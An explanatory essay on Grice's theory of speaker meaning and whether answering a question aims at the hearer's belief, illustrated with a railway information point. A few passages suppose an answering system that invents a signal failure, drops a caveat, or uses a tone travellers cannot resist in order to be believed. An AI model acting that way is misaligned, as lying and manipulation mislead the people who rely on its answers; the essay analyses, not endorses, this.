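# Gricean communicative intention and whether assertion aims at the hearer's belief

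## The question and the argument that every answer aims at belief

Assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case, for example that a train is late. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about what speakers do when they make an assertion. One old answer is that they try to get someone to believe what they say. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that every assertion involves "an effort to make the intended interpreter believe what is asserted" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*). The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known version of this idea in *Meaning* (1957). On his view, a speaker who tells people something intends them to believe it, and to do so partly because they recognise that intention. Machines now answer questions too, and if the view is right, it seems that anything that answers a question is trying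 to get the questioner to believe the answer.

A traveller at a railway station asks an automated information point whether the 9:15 is running. The system looks up the service and answers, "It is cancelled," and the traveller goes off to find a bus. The answer changed what the traveller believed, but it is harder to say whether the system was trying to change it. Most people would say that a clerk who gave the same reply was trying to inform the traveller, yet it is not obvious what the trying adds to giving the right words to the person who asked for them. The information point can stand for any answering system, meaning a machine that takes questions and returns answers, from a timetable program to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it).

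### What an answerer does

The standard vocabulary for separating an answer from its effects comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's lectures, published in 1962 as *How To Do Things with Words*. Austin called uttering a sentence with a certain sense and reference the locutionary act. He distinguished this from the illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does *in* saying the sentence, and the perlocutionary act, which is what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. At the station, the locutionary act is producing the words "It is cancelled" with "it" referring to the 9:15. Stating that the train will not run is an illocutionary act, and so is answering the traveller's question. Austin's list of examples begins with "asking or answering a question". Convincing the traveller, annoying them and sending them to the bus stop are all perlocutionary acts.

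Austin offered several tests for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts and admitted that the verbal ones were slippery. One is that a speaker can usually perform an illocutionary act by naming it. Saying "I warn you that the ice is thin" warns the hearer, but saying "I convince you that the ice is thin" doesn't convince them. In another test, a judge who hears what the speaker said should be able to decide which illocutionary act took place, but not which perlocutionary effects followed. From a recording of the information point, the judge could tell that the system answered the question, but would have to ask the traveller whether they believed the answer.

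The hearer still matters to the illocutionary act. Austin held that I have not warned people unless they hear what I say and take it in a certain way, an effect he called uptake. But uptake is understanding, and a traveller may understand the reply while suspecting that the screen is broken. On this scheme, the hearer's belief is a perlocutionary effect.

That leaves open whether an answerer has to be trying for belief, because a speaker can perform an illocutionary act for the sake of a perlocutionary effect. Austin called such an effect the perlocutionary object of the act and distinguished it from a mere sequel. For example, someone who tries to warn a friend may only alarm him. Austin also denied that an illocutionary verb always means "trying to" plus a perlocutionary verb. Arguing is not the same as trying to convince, since one can also try to argue and fail. He was tentative about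 plain stating, and thought the most one could plausibly maintain is that it has no specific perlocutionary object, whereas informing and arguing each have one.

The remark bears on a distinction between asserting and telling. An assertion need not address anyone in particular, whereas telling is asserting something to a particular hearer in order to inform them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill says that the station is closed, thinking that Lisa is still in the room after she has left. Bill has failed to tell Lisa that the station is closed, but he still seems to have asserted it. Austin would have hesitated to call this an assertion, because he thought that stating needs uptake as much as warning does. According to the encyclopedia entry, this requirement is less plausible for a verb like "assert", which has no grammatical place for a hearer.

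Saying the words is not enough for either asserting or telling. Someone who says "If the 9:15 is cancelled, there will be a queue for the bus" has not asserted that the 9:15 is cancelled, a point that goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. An assertion also need not tell anybody anything. If a departure board displays "The 9:15 is cancelled" above an empty concourse, that is at most an assertion. Saying the same thing to someone who has just asked at the information point looks much more like telling. So one could consistently hold that telling aims at belief and that asserting, as such, does not.

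### Four senses of aiming at belief

The claim that an answer aims at the asker's belief can mean four things, and people who disagree about it do not always mean the same one.

In the most demanding sense, a speaker who aims at belief intends the hearer to believe what is said. The clerk at the window intends the traveller to believe that the 9:15 is cancelled. If the traveller says that this can't be right, a clerk with this intention has so far failed and has some reason to do more, such as turning the monitor round or mentioning the fallen tree on the line. The clerk doesn't need a conscious plan. Grice thought that explicitly formulated intentions of this kind were comparatively rare in speech, and said he did not want to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences".

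Producing a belief can also be the function of an act. Philosophers use "proper function" for the effect that explains why a trait, device or practice persists. The heart's proper function is to pump blood, even though hearts don't intend anything. Kelp (2018), in *Assertion: A Function First Account*, argues that assertion has the function of generating knowledge in hearers. On the usual view, knowing something includes believing it, so an assertion that fulfilled this function would also produce a belief. The bored clerk who does not care what travellers think would still be performing an act with that function, much as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

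Alternatively, a norm may make belief the standard of success. A chess player who moves pieces absent-mindedly can still lose the game, because the standard applies to the move whatever the player had in mind. Marsili, writing about truth rather than belief, points out that breaking a rule of assertion means doing something impermissible, while missing an aim means only falling short. A careful person can typically try to achieve an aim and fail, but people who do their best to follow a rule are usually not penalised. If belief is an aim and not a rule, we can say that a clerk whom the traveller refuses to believe has fallen short without doing anything wrong.

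Some proposed rules do mention the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Manuel García-Carpintero's rule that one must assert something only if one's audience thereby comes to be in a position to know it. Even this rule doesn't require the hearer to believe what is asserted, since a stubborn traveller can be in a position to know that the train is cancelled and still not believe it.

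In the weakest sense, the speaker merely foresees the belief. Austin remarks that if you throw a tomato at a political meeting, other people will probably conclude that you hold certain political opinions, whether or not you meant them to. Someone may likewise deter a friend from a plan by telling him its consequences, without meaning to put him off. The clerk knows that travellers mostly believe what clerks say, and the engineer who built the information point knows that they mostly believe the information it gives. Knowing this is not yet aiming at belief, although an observer can easily mistake one for the other. Grice observes that we are presumed "to intend the normal consequences of our actions", and being believed is a normal consequence of answering a question.

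### The argument

The argument that every answer aims at belief uses the most demanding of these senses, in which the speaker intends the hearer to have the belief. The argument runs as follows, where *p* is any claim.

(1) A system that answers a question does what a human answerer does, which is to tell the asker something.

(2) To tell someone that *p* is to mean that *p* in addressing them.

(3) To mean that *p* is to intend the hearer to believe *p* by recognising that intention.

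(4) Whatever intends a belief has that belief as a goal.

(5) So every answering system has its asker's beliefs as a goal.

When the system at the station answers the traveller, it tells the traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled. If it tells the traveller this, it means it. If it means it, it intends the traveller to believe it. If it intends the traveller to believe it, the traveller's belief is one of its goals. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these four premises or show that a word such as "intend" or "goal" changes its meaning partway through the argument.

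Premises (2) and (3) have the form of definitions, but the argument needs only one direction of each. It needs telling to require meaning, and meaning to require the intention. A speaker who means something without intending anyone to believe it would therefore be a counterexample to (3) that undermines the argument. If a speaker had the intention but failed to mean anything, (3) would be wrong as a definition, but the argument would be unaffected.

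Premise (1) is the only one that mentions machines. It claims both that people who answer questions thereby tell the asker something and that answering systems do the same. Ordinary speech supports the claim about systems, since people readily say that the machine told them the train was cancelled. The exchange itself also supports it, since the traveller asks, gets a reply that fits the question, and acts on it. But someone could accept everything the argument implies about the clerk and still hold that the information point only produces the sentence a teller would have produced.

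According to premise (2), telling is meaning something with an addressee. The premise concerns speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion and often differs from what the sentence means in general. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question, but the person who says it is usually making a request. The sentence "It is cancelled" does not specify which train is cancelled, but a clerk at the information point who said it in reply to the traveller would mean that the 9:15 is.

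Premise (3) is part of Grice's analysis of telling someone something. Grice was analysing meaning rather than trying to define assertion, but he wanted his account to distinguish telling from merely "getting someone to think", and he located the difference in the role of the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention. The premise reflects a broader thesis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* calls intentionalism, that what we intend to convey determines what we mean and communicate. Intentionalism is weaker than (3), because a philosopher can accept it and think that the speaker must intend some effect other than belief in *p*. Grice himself moved in that direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), by 1968 he required a speaker making a statement to intend the hearer to think that the speaker believes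 it, with the hearer's own belief as a frequent further purpose. Premise (3) follows his 1957 version. Other philosophers explain assertion without appealing to the speaker's intentions, using instead a commitment that the speaker undertakes, a norm or a function.

Premise (4) can seem trivially true. It requires only a thin sense of "goal", in which a goal is any state of affairs that something acts to bring about, even if the goal is weak or only a means to something else. The clerk may want the traveller to believe that the train is cancelled only so that the traveller catches the bus. Grice allowed for such chains of intentions, but held that only the primary one, here to produce the belief, bears on what the speaker means. With machines, however, the word "goal" also suggests the objective, the quantity that a system is trained or designed to maximize. As stated, the premise does not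 require that everything a system intends appear in its objective.

Whether assertion aims at the hearer's belief matters in practice to a designer who wants a system to answer questions without trying to influence the people who ask them, because a system with a goal has a reason to prefer whatever serves it. Suppose a traveller asks about the 9:15 train, which the operator's data feed lists as cancelled, and the feed has been wrong twice this week. The system could reply only "It is cancelled", or it could add that the notice is provisional. It could instead add that there is a signal failure down the line, which makes the cancellation easier to believe whether or not anyone has reported one. If the system's goal is for the traveller to believe that the train is cancelled, it has a reason to leave out the warning and mention the signal failure. If it could learn which travellers trust a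 confident tone and which trust an apology, it would have a reason to use that too. Other goals, such as accuracy, might outweigh these reasons but would not remove them.

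## Grice's analysis of telling someone something

Premise (3) of the argument comes from *Meaning*, a paper in which Grice reached his analysis by trying simpler ones and finding cases that they got wrong. He began by distinguishing natural from non-natural meaning. Spots mean measles in the natural sense. If they mean measles, then the patient has measles, and it makes no sense to add that he hasn't. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean in the non-natural sense that the bus is full, but the conductor may have made a mistake and there may be seats left. We can also ask what somebody meant by ringing the bell, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

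Grice considered a causal theory of the difference between the bell and the spots, which he took from the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson. Roughly, a sign means something on this theory if it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience and that attitude tends to make speakers use the sign. Grice objected that men tend to put on a tail coat when they think they are going to a dance, and people who see them do it tend to conclude that they are going to one. Yet putting on the coat doesn't mean, in the way that words do, that the wearer is going to a dance. Stevenson had added that the tendencies must depend on conditioning that accompanies the sign's use in communication. Grice replied that if this conditioning includes any learned response, the theory still counts the tail coat as meaningful, and if the emphasis is on "communication", the theory assumes what it was supposed to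 explain. So on Grice's view, the fact that an information point regularly leaves travellers with beliefs about trains would not show that it means anything by its answers.

### From the handkerchief to the drawing

Grice looked instead at what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. The simplest proposal is that people mean something by an action if they intend it to produce a belief in somebody. But suppose that I leave another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think he did it. I intend the detective to have a belief, yet I have not told the detective anything, and my plan depends on his not finding out what I am up to. Grice concluded that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention behind the utterance. ("Utterance" here covers gestures, drawings and anything else that might mean something.)

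Openly intending someone to believe something is still not enough for telling them it. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, intending her to believe that John is dead and making no secret of that intention. A child who feels faint lets her mother see how pale she is, hoping that her mother will draw her own conclusions. Grice thought that neither Herod nor the child means anything in the relevant sense. They are "deliberately and openly letting someone know" something, which falls short of telling.

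Grice compared two ways of informing Mr X that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. In one, I show Mr X a photograph of the two of them. In the other, I show him a drawing I have made of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if I had left it in his room by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises what I intend. But he has no reason to believe what the drawing depicts unless he takes me to be informing him and not just doodling. Grice held that I mean something by the drawing but not by the photograph, because meaning something requires that recognition of my intention help produce the belief.

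A deliberate frown looks like a counterexample because it can surely mean something, yet recognising my intention seems to make no difference to its effect. People who see me frown would conclude that I am displeased whether I frowned spontaneously or on purpose. Grice answered that we should imagine onlookers who can see that the frown is deliberate but don't take it as an attempt to convey displeasure. They might suppose that I am exercising my face. They would then have much less reason to think me displeased, so recognising my intention does give people part of their reason for the belief.

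The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts the analysis to assertion. On this version, a speaker asserts that *p* by an utterance if and only if there is a hearer such that the speaker intends

(i) the utterance to produce in the hearer the belief that *p*;

(ii) the hearer to recognise intention (i);

(iii) the hearer to believe that *p* at least partly for the reason that the speaker has intention (i).

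The definition requires a hearer, so it fits telling better than asserting. A clerk who tells a traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled intends the traveller to believe this, to recognize that intention, and to treat it as a reason for believing that the train is cancelled.

Somebody's intention to make me believe a thing can be a reason to believe it. Sperber and Wilson (1996) illustrate this in *Relevance*, a book on how people understand one another. If Mary wants Peter to know that she has a sore throat now, she can let him hear her hoarse voice, and he needn't notice that she is informing him of anything. If she wants him to know that she had a sore throat last Christmas Eve, she has no such evidence to offer, but she can tell him. Her saying so is direct evidence that she intends to inform him of it. If Peter assumes that she is sincere and that she would know, her intention is good evidence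 that she had a sore throat that day. The traveller at the station is in Peter's position. Nothing in the ticket hall shows whether a train forty miles away is running, but the clerk evidently intends to inform the traveller that it isn't, and clerks usually know.

Clause (iii) is the most disputed of the three. Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, imagines saying "I can speak in a squeaky voice" in a squeaky voice. The utterance itself shows that the claim is true, so the hearer doesn't need to rely on the speaker's intention, yet the speaker surely means what he says. Neale thinks Grice should drop or at least modify the clause, and doubts that it would be so bad to say that Herod meant that John was dead.

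Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, object that there is no sharp line between showing and telling. A railway official who replies "12.48" in a neutral voice, when a passenger asks for the next train to Oxford, offers no evidence except his intention to inform. Someone who answers a similar question by pointing at a clock offers the clock itself as evidence. Many cases lie in between. For example, a woman who is asked whether her leg is bandaged might lift the hem of her long skirt just far enough to show what could be the end of a bandage. Her questioner has to trust her a little. The higher she lifts the skirt, the less trust he needs, and there is no point at which meaning stops and showing begins. Sperber and Wilson therefore leave clause (iii) out of their own account of communication.

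Removing clause (iii) would delete the words "by recognising that intention" from premise (3) but keep the intention to produce a belief, which is all the argument about answering systems requires. The dispute also matters less for answers to questions than for cases like showing someone a severed head, because most people who ask about a train have only the reply as evidence. A clerk who turns the monitor round for a doubtful traveller is showing as well as telling.

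### Reasons, control and the primary intention

Grice's summary formula, on which the speaker intends to produce an effect "by means of the recognition of this intention", requires more than a chain of causes in which the hearer recognises an intention and a belief follows. The recognition must also give the hearer a reason for the response. Grice illustrated this with an example. Suppose I tell a man that I will grunt in a special way when I want him to blush, and he is so constituted that from then on he blushes whenever he hears the grunt and recognises my intention. I intend the effect, he recognises that I intend it, and his recognition brings it about. Grice did not think that the grunt meant anything, since the man's recognition makes him blush without giving him a reason to.

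Another of his examples fails for a different reason. I want a very greedy man to leave my room, so I throw a pound note out of the window. The money gives him a reason to go, and it would work just as well if he thought I had dropped it. If I point to the door instead and he goes, he does so partly because he sees that I want him to. Grice drew the same contrast between a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way and one who stops it by waving.

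Grice inferred from the grunt example that the intended effect must be in some sense within the audience's control. This is harder to defend when the effect is a belief than when it is leaving a room. A traveller can't decide to believe that the 9:15 is running because it would be convenient. Grice wondered whether he was punning on "reason", since reasons for believing are a matter of evidence and reasons for acting are not. He replied that people do "refuse to believe" things, and in the end asked only that the effect be the sort of thing an audience can control. Perhaps the safest reading is that hearers can weigh what a speaker tells them, whereas the man who blushes at the grunt has nothing to weigh. The traveller can wonder whether the clerk would know, ask another member of staff, or suspend judgement.

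Grice counted only the primary intention, to produce the belief, towards what a speaker means, because any further effect depends on the belief alone. A traveller who believes what the clerk says will go and find the bus without having to notice that the clerk had the bus in mind. A speaker can therefore tell people something openly while hiding the purpose of telling them. To send business to a cousin who drives the taxi outside, a clerk may truthfully tell travellers that the train is cancelled. The clerk means only that the train is cancelled, and has told them so openly, even without mentioning the cousin.

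In all these examples, a person produces the utterance. For things that mean something without being speakers, Grice suggested that "x meant something" is roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x", but he noticed an exception. A traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. He thought that there was still "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions", but did not say what sort. An automatic announcement that the 9:15 is cancelled is similar. Somebody at the railway intended the system to inform people about cancellations, but quite possibly nobody has yet heard about this particular cancellation.

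### Hidden intentions

Grice's clauses make the speaker's intention to produce a belief open to the hearer, but they do not make everything about that intention open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of this from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. An employee is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. The boss would be pleased to see this, but a plain signal would offend him. When the employee picks up a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost like a spontaneous smile of pleasure, and he intends the boss to spot the difference. The boss should then reason that the smile is fake, that an employee would hardly bluff his own boss, and that the man must really have a good hand and be hoping to give it away by a smile that looks genuine.

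The employee intends the boss to believe that the hand is good. He also intends the boss to recognise this intention, and he intends that recognition to be the boss's reason for the belief. All three clauses hold, yet the employee has not told the boss that he has a good hand, and has gone to some trouble to avoid telling him. The boss thinks he has seen through a trick, but the employee wanted him to see through it.

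The British philosopher P. F. Strawson had found this kind of gap in 1964. Neale illustrates it with a man who thinks a house is full of rats and doesn't want to tell the friend who is about to buy it. He lets some rats loose there while the friend watches, knowing that the friend believes himself unobserved. Strawson proposed a fourth clause, requiring the speaker also to intend the hearer to recognise the intention in clause (ii), and so to see that the speaker wanted the intention to be noticed. The employee doesn't meet this requirement, because he wants the boss to think that the fake smile was supposed to pass for a real one.

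However, one can still describe a speaker who satisfies the fourth clause but hides an intention one level higher. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued in 1972 that five conditions were needed, where Strawson had given four, and pointed out that longer lists would invite more complicated deceptions. The list of conditions might therefore never be complete. This is a problem for Grice's attempt to define meaning, but not for the argument about answering systems, which doesn't require the three clauses to be sufficient.

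Philosophers have tried several ways of stopping the regress. Grice considered saying that it stops by itself, because at some level the deceptive intention becomes too complicated for anyone to have. Neither he nor Schiffer was satisfied with this answer, which doesn't specify the level and makes the nature of communication depend on how much complexity people can handle. Schiffer preferred to require that the speaker try to make the intention mutual knowledge. Two people who sit facing each other across a candle both know that it is there, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without limit. He thought the series harmless, since a person who knows that Berlin is in Germany arguably also knows that she knows it, and knows that too. Sperber and Wilson objected that, on the standard definition, people who have mutual knowledge know that they have it.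 But two people can look at the same object and identify it differently, so they can never be certain that they have mutual knowledge, and speakers would be aiming at something they could not achieve.

A neater solution is to have one intention that refers to itself. Grice's original formula had this form, and he remarked that it only seemed to involve a paradox. Neale notes that by his later lectures Grice had replaced the self-referring intention with separate ones. Other philosophers kept it, among them John Searle, who thought that the intended effect should be understanding rather than belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Sperber and Wilson. Suppose that the clerk intends the traveller to believe that the train is cancelled and to recognise this whole intention. To spell out what the traveller has to recognise, we must state the intention again, including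 the part about recognising it, which then has to be spelled out too. The content is therefore infinitely long, and no human mind could grasp it. A defender might answer that "This sentence is in English" refers to itself and is only five words long. It is less clear whether an intention can refer to itself this simply, since the hearer has to work out what the intention is.

In 1969 Grice chose to forbid the deception directly. Roughly, the speaker must not intend the hearer to rely on any step of reasoning while also intending the hearer to think that the speaker has no such intention. The employee breaks this rule because he relies on the boss noticing that the smile is fake and wants the boss to believe that he hoped it would pass as real. Grice later worried that the rule might look ad hoc, and Schiffer doubted that it would deal with his most intricate cases. But it has one large advantage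 over the other proposals: a speaker can comply with it without thinking about it. The clerk doesn't need an intention about an intention about an intention, as long as the clerk isn't hiding one. Neale adopts a similar condition in his reconstruction.

### Open influence and manipulation

The handkerchief works only if the detective fails to recognise the intention behind it, whereas the clerk's answer works because the traveller does recognise the intention. The designer who doesn't want a system to influence the people who question it needs this distinction, because "influence" covers both cases. If manipulation means changing what people believe by hidden means or by means that bypass their judgement, then telling someone something in Grice's sense is not by itself manipulation. The teller lets the hearer see that he wants her to believe something, and offers this as a reason that she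 can reject.

Some tactics that would help a system produce belief are not forms of telling. If the information point learned that a certain tone of voice makes anxious travellers believe it, and used that tone because it works whether or not they have any reason to trust the system, the tone would be like the grunt. If the effect also depended on the travellers not noticing why the system used that tone, the tone would be like the handkerchief.

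Other tactics do involve telling people something. A system that invented a signal failure to make the cancellation more convincing would be lying, and a liar can satisfy all three of Grice's clauses. Liars want people to believe them, to recognize that intention, and to treat it as a reason to believe. They hide only what they themselves think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Bach and Robert Harnish objected to Grice's rule against hidden intentions by asking why a theory of communication should exclude elaborate deceptions about intentions but include simple lies. One answer is that a lie still tells the hearer something, while the smile at the bridge table does not.

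The act of telling also differs from the goal it serves. Grice wrote that if recognition plays no part in producing the belief, "something will have gone wrong" with the fulfilment of the speaker's intentions. A speaker who cared about that would have no use for covert methods, because they would not want a belief produced without recognition. Most clerks would be just as happy if the traveller read the news on the departure board. Their goal is the belief described in clause (i), and openness is part of how they pursue it. Premise (4) includes only the goal. A system could pursue the same goal by telling people things, by showing them the data feed, or by finding out which tone of voice they can't resist.

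## Answers given without trying to make the hearer believe them

In an oral exam on history, the examiner asks when the Battle of Waterloo took place, and the candidate answers, "The Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815." The candidate means what she says, but she isn't trying to get the examiner to believe it. The examiner already believes it and would still believe it whatever she answered. According to premise (3), to mean something is to intend the hearer to believe it. If the candidate means that the battle took place in 1815, the premise is false as it stands.

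Grice himself raised this case, along with several others that count against his 1957 analysis, in *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), later included in *Studies in the Way of Words*. He still held that meaning something is a matter of intending an effect on a hearer, but he looked for an effect that both the candidate and the teacher who first told her the date intend.

### Hearers who already believe it, and hearers who won't

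The examiner is one of several hearers who already believe *p*. In another of Grice's cases, a mother tells her child that it's no good denying that he broke the window, and the child says, "Yes, I did." She is already sure he broke it and wants him to say so. In a reminder, a man asks what a girl's name was, and his friend says "Rose". The man has believed all along that her name is Rose, but it has slipped his mind. People also go over facts that everyone present knows, as a station manager might at a morning briefing before deciding where to send the staff.

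Other speakers address people who won't believe them. Grice imagined a countersuggestible man who thinks that an acquaintance is nearly always wrong, or who can't bear to agree with him. The acquaintance knows this and says, "My mother thinks very highly of you," intending the man to conclude that she has a low opinion of him. Grice was somewhat inclined to say that the acquaintance nevertheless meant that his mother thinks well of the man. If so, the acquaintance meant the opposite of what he wanted the man to believe.

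Vlach's *Speaker's meaning* (1981) gives an example that involves no trickery, which Green retells in *Assertion and Convention*. Joan of Arc says to her accusers, "God tells me what to do." She knows how prejudiced they are and does not intend any of them to believe her. Yet she is sincere, is addressing them, and surely means what she says.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the stonewaller, who repeats an assertion with no hope of convincing the hearer of anything. He may be lying, like a suspect who says for the tenth time that he was home that night, to detectives who have film of him somewhere else. He may also be telling the truth to people who made up their minds about him long ago.

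### Conclusions that rest on an argument

Grice's analysis also requires the hearer to rely on the speaker's intention as a reason for the belief. Someone who argues "*p*, and *q*, therefore *r*" wants the hearer to believe *r*, but expects the premises to persuade the hearer and isn't asking for trust. Vlach's version, again in Green's retelling, concerns a mathematics teacher who has just proved Desargues's theorem and finishes by stating it to the class. She wants her pupils to believe it because of the proof, and would be disappointed if any of them believed it even partly because she wanted them to. Green thinks this is a counterexample unless there is some reason to deny that people can assert what they have just proved.

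The teacher's case, like that of the man with the squeaky voice, counts only against the words "by recognising that intention" in premise (3). She does intend her pupils to believe the theorem, so her case weakens the argument about answering systems less than the candidate's does.

### The schoolmaster and the candidate

One could answer that cases where the speaker isn't trying to produce a belief are secondary uses of language. Perhaps speakers conventionally use the indicative mood ("It is raining" as opposed to "Is it raining?") to signal that they intend to produce a belief, and adapt it to other purposes when the circumstances make those purposes clear. The exam candidate would then be showing what she knows by using a form of words designed for informing people.

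Grice saw a difficulty with this answer. Suppose a schoolmaster teaches a new class the date of Waterloo, goes over it with an older class before the exam, and then hears a candidate give it as her answer. He and the candidate use the same sentence each time, but the intended responses differ. If what speakers mean depends on the response they intend, then the schoolmaster means one thing in the first lesson and another in the revision class, and the candidate means something else again. Grice found this implausible. The candidate may well intend the examiner to believe that she thinks the battle took place in 1815, but it would be odd to say that she meant that she *thought* it took place then, whereas the schoolmaster had meant that it did.

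To meet this worry, any repair must identify an intention that the candidate and the schoolmaster share, so that they can mean the same thing. Finding some intention for each awkward case is usually easy but not sufficient.

### Having the fact in mind

Grice's first repair was to make the intended effect an "activated belief", which involves both believing that *p* and having it in mind. A person can lack an activated belief about the girl's name because he doesn't know it, or because he knows it but can't bring it to mind. In either case, a speaker who tells him that her name is Rose intends him to end up with the same activated belief. The repair therefore covers the reminder and also the manager's briefing, since the staff may know each fact without having all of them in mind together.

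The reminder then raises a problem for another part of the analysis, the requirement that the hearer rely on the speaker's intention. If the name is on the tip of the man's tongue, it will come back to him as soon as he hears it, whatever he makes of his friend's intentions. The friend can't expect recognition of the intention to help the man remember, and Grice thought that people cannot intend what they don't expect. He considered applying the requirement only when the speaker is trying to supply a missing belief, and dropping it when the hearer already has the belief but doesn't have it in mind.

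That repair handles the reminder but not the theorem. The pupils lack the belief at the start of the lesson, so the requirement still applies to their teacher, who doesn't want them to rely on her intention. The repair doesn't help with the exam either, because the examiner already believes that the battle took place in 1815 and, having just asked about it, has it in mind. The same is true of the mother and the broken window. The countersuggestible man, Joan's accusers and the stonewaller's audience are not meant to end up with the belief, activated or not.

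### Showing what one thinks

Grice's next, more radical proposal was that to mean that *p* is to intend the hearer to think that the speaker thinks that *p*. His reason was that a hearer who takes a speaker's word for something normally does so because he thinks the speaker believes it. The speaker often also hopes that the hearer will go on to believe *p* himself, and may care mainly about this, but on Grice's account it is a further effect and not part of meaning that *p*.

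Grice called an utterance "exhibitive" when the speaker intends to show the hearer that he has a certain attitude, such as a belief or an intention, and "protreptic" when he intends, by showing the attitude, to get the hearer to adopt a corresponding one. The exam answer is purely exhibitive, while the schoolmaster's first lesson is also protreptic. Grice needed both categories because orders aren't purely exhibitive. A guard who says "You shall not cross the barrier" may only be letting people know what he intends. If he says "Do not cross the barrier", he also intends them to form the intention not to cross.

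The proposal meets the condition set by the cases of the schoolmaster and the candidate. Both intend their hearers to think that they believe the battle took place in 1815, so both can mean that it did. They differ only in what they hope will follow. The proposal also fits the countersuggestible man, who is intended to think that his acquaintance is sincere but wrong. In the reminder case, the friend's intention can again be a reason for the effect, because it bears on what the friend thinks, even if it plays no part in bringing back the name. The briefing case needs a small addition to the proposal, because the staff already know what the manager believes. Grice suggested that they don't know he has these facts in mind until he speaks.

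Grice's revision formally handles the theorem case. The teacher's statement gives her pupils a reason to think that she believes the theorem, and the proof gives them a reason to believe it themselves. But they never doubted that she believed it, and she would be surprised to learn that she was trying to communicate her belief. Neale reports a general worry of this kind, which he credits to John McDowell. Most people think that the main purpose of communication is to pass on information about the world, but Grice's revision makes it to pass on information about the speaker's state of mind.

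The child who admits breaking the window is still a problem for Grice's theory. His mother already knows that he broke it and that he knows he did, and she knows he has it in mind because she has just accused him. Grice suggested that the child might intend her to think he is willing to say he did it. But he noticed that this relies on the notion of saying something, which his theory was supposed to help explain.

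Neale offers a reminder as a counterexample to the revision. A man has invited someone to dinner at half past seven, and a friend who is with him has already said that he doubts the guest will come. At seven the two are deep in a philosophical conversation, and the friend, seeing that the host has lost track of the time, says, "He'll be here in half an hour." Given what he said earlier, the friend cannot expect the host to conclude that he believes this. He wants the host to have the guest's arrival in mind. Neale's first thought is that Grice may need a clause with two alternatives, under which the speaker intends the hearer to form a belief about the speaker in some cases and to have an active belief in *p* in others.

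Double bluffs are harder to fit in. Suppose a man and a woman are racing to be first to view a flat, and she asks him whether the 9:15 train is running. He knows that she expects him to lie, so he tells her truthfully that it is cancelled, hoping that she will go to the platform. He wants her to believe that the train is running and to think that he believes it too. Neither half of Neale's clause describes him. Unlike the acquaintance of the countersuggestible man, who wanted to seem honest but mistaken, he wants her to think he is lying.

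Whether the revision covers Joan of Arc depends on whether her accusers think she is sincere. If they think she sincerely reports voices that come from the devil, she can intend them to see that she believes what she says. If she knows they are certain she is a fraud, she cannot hope to convince them of her sincerity or her mission. She is then in the stonewaller's position, but she can still tell them that God speaks to her.

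### Speaking to nobody

Every speaker so far has had a hearer, but people can also speak or write without one. Green mentions a man who says unkind words to a portrait of his wealthy uncle, which is all the uncle left him. The Open University asks its students about diary writers, people who confide in their dogs, and Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Someone who puts up a notice such as "This bridge is dangerous" need not have any particular reader in mind, and the notice may never have a reader.

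Grice thought that such speakers do mean something. He sorted the cases by how the speaker thinks of the audience. People who put up notices think somebody may read them, and diarists may expect to reread their entries. People who rehearse a speech imagine an audience they know is absent. Someone who makes notes to clear up a problem, or who thinks silently in words, may neither expect nor imagine an audience.

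His final definition, Redefinition V, was supposed to cover them all. It replaces the actual hearer with anyone who has a certain property, such as knowing English, or being the diarist at a later date. Leaving out some details, a speaker who means that *p* intends the utterance to be such that

(a) anyone with that property would think, by recognising what the speaker intends, that the speaker thinks that *p*;

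(b) where the utterance is protreptic, anyone with the property who actually comes across it would go on to believe that *p*;

(c) nobody is supposed to rely on a step of reasoning while thinking that the speaker intends them to do without it.

Condition (c) is Grice's rule against hidden intentions, adapted to an audience that may not exist. Redefinition V now easily covers the notice on the bridge, the departure board in the empty concourse and the diary that its writer means to reread. It also allows for secrecy. A diarist may be writing down exactly what she would hide from a visitor, which counts against the simpler proposal that solitary speakers intend to inform anyone who happens to be present. On Grice's definition she needs only to intend that her sentence be one from which an English reader *would* learn what she thinks, and she can intend this while taking care that no English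 reader gets the book.

But it isn't clear that she intends even that much. Suppose she writes the page to calm down and then burns it. She wrote in English, so anyone who read English would have learned from it what she thought, and she would have agreed with this if asked. This shows that she could foresee the effect on a reader, but not that she was aiming at it. The nephew's words to the portrait would likewise have revealed to an eavesdropper what he thought of his uncle, but this may have played no part in his reasons for saying them. Schiffer viewed a proposal much like Grice's unfavourably. His 1972 book *Meaning* had set out to explain linguistic meaning by speaker meaning, and speaker meaning by intention. Reiland (2018), in *Review of Gary Ostertag's (ed.) Meanings and Other Things*, reports that Schiffer later dismantled this programme in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987).

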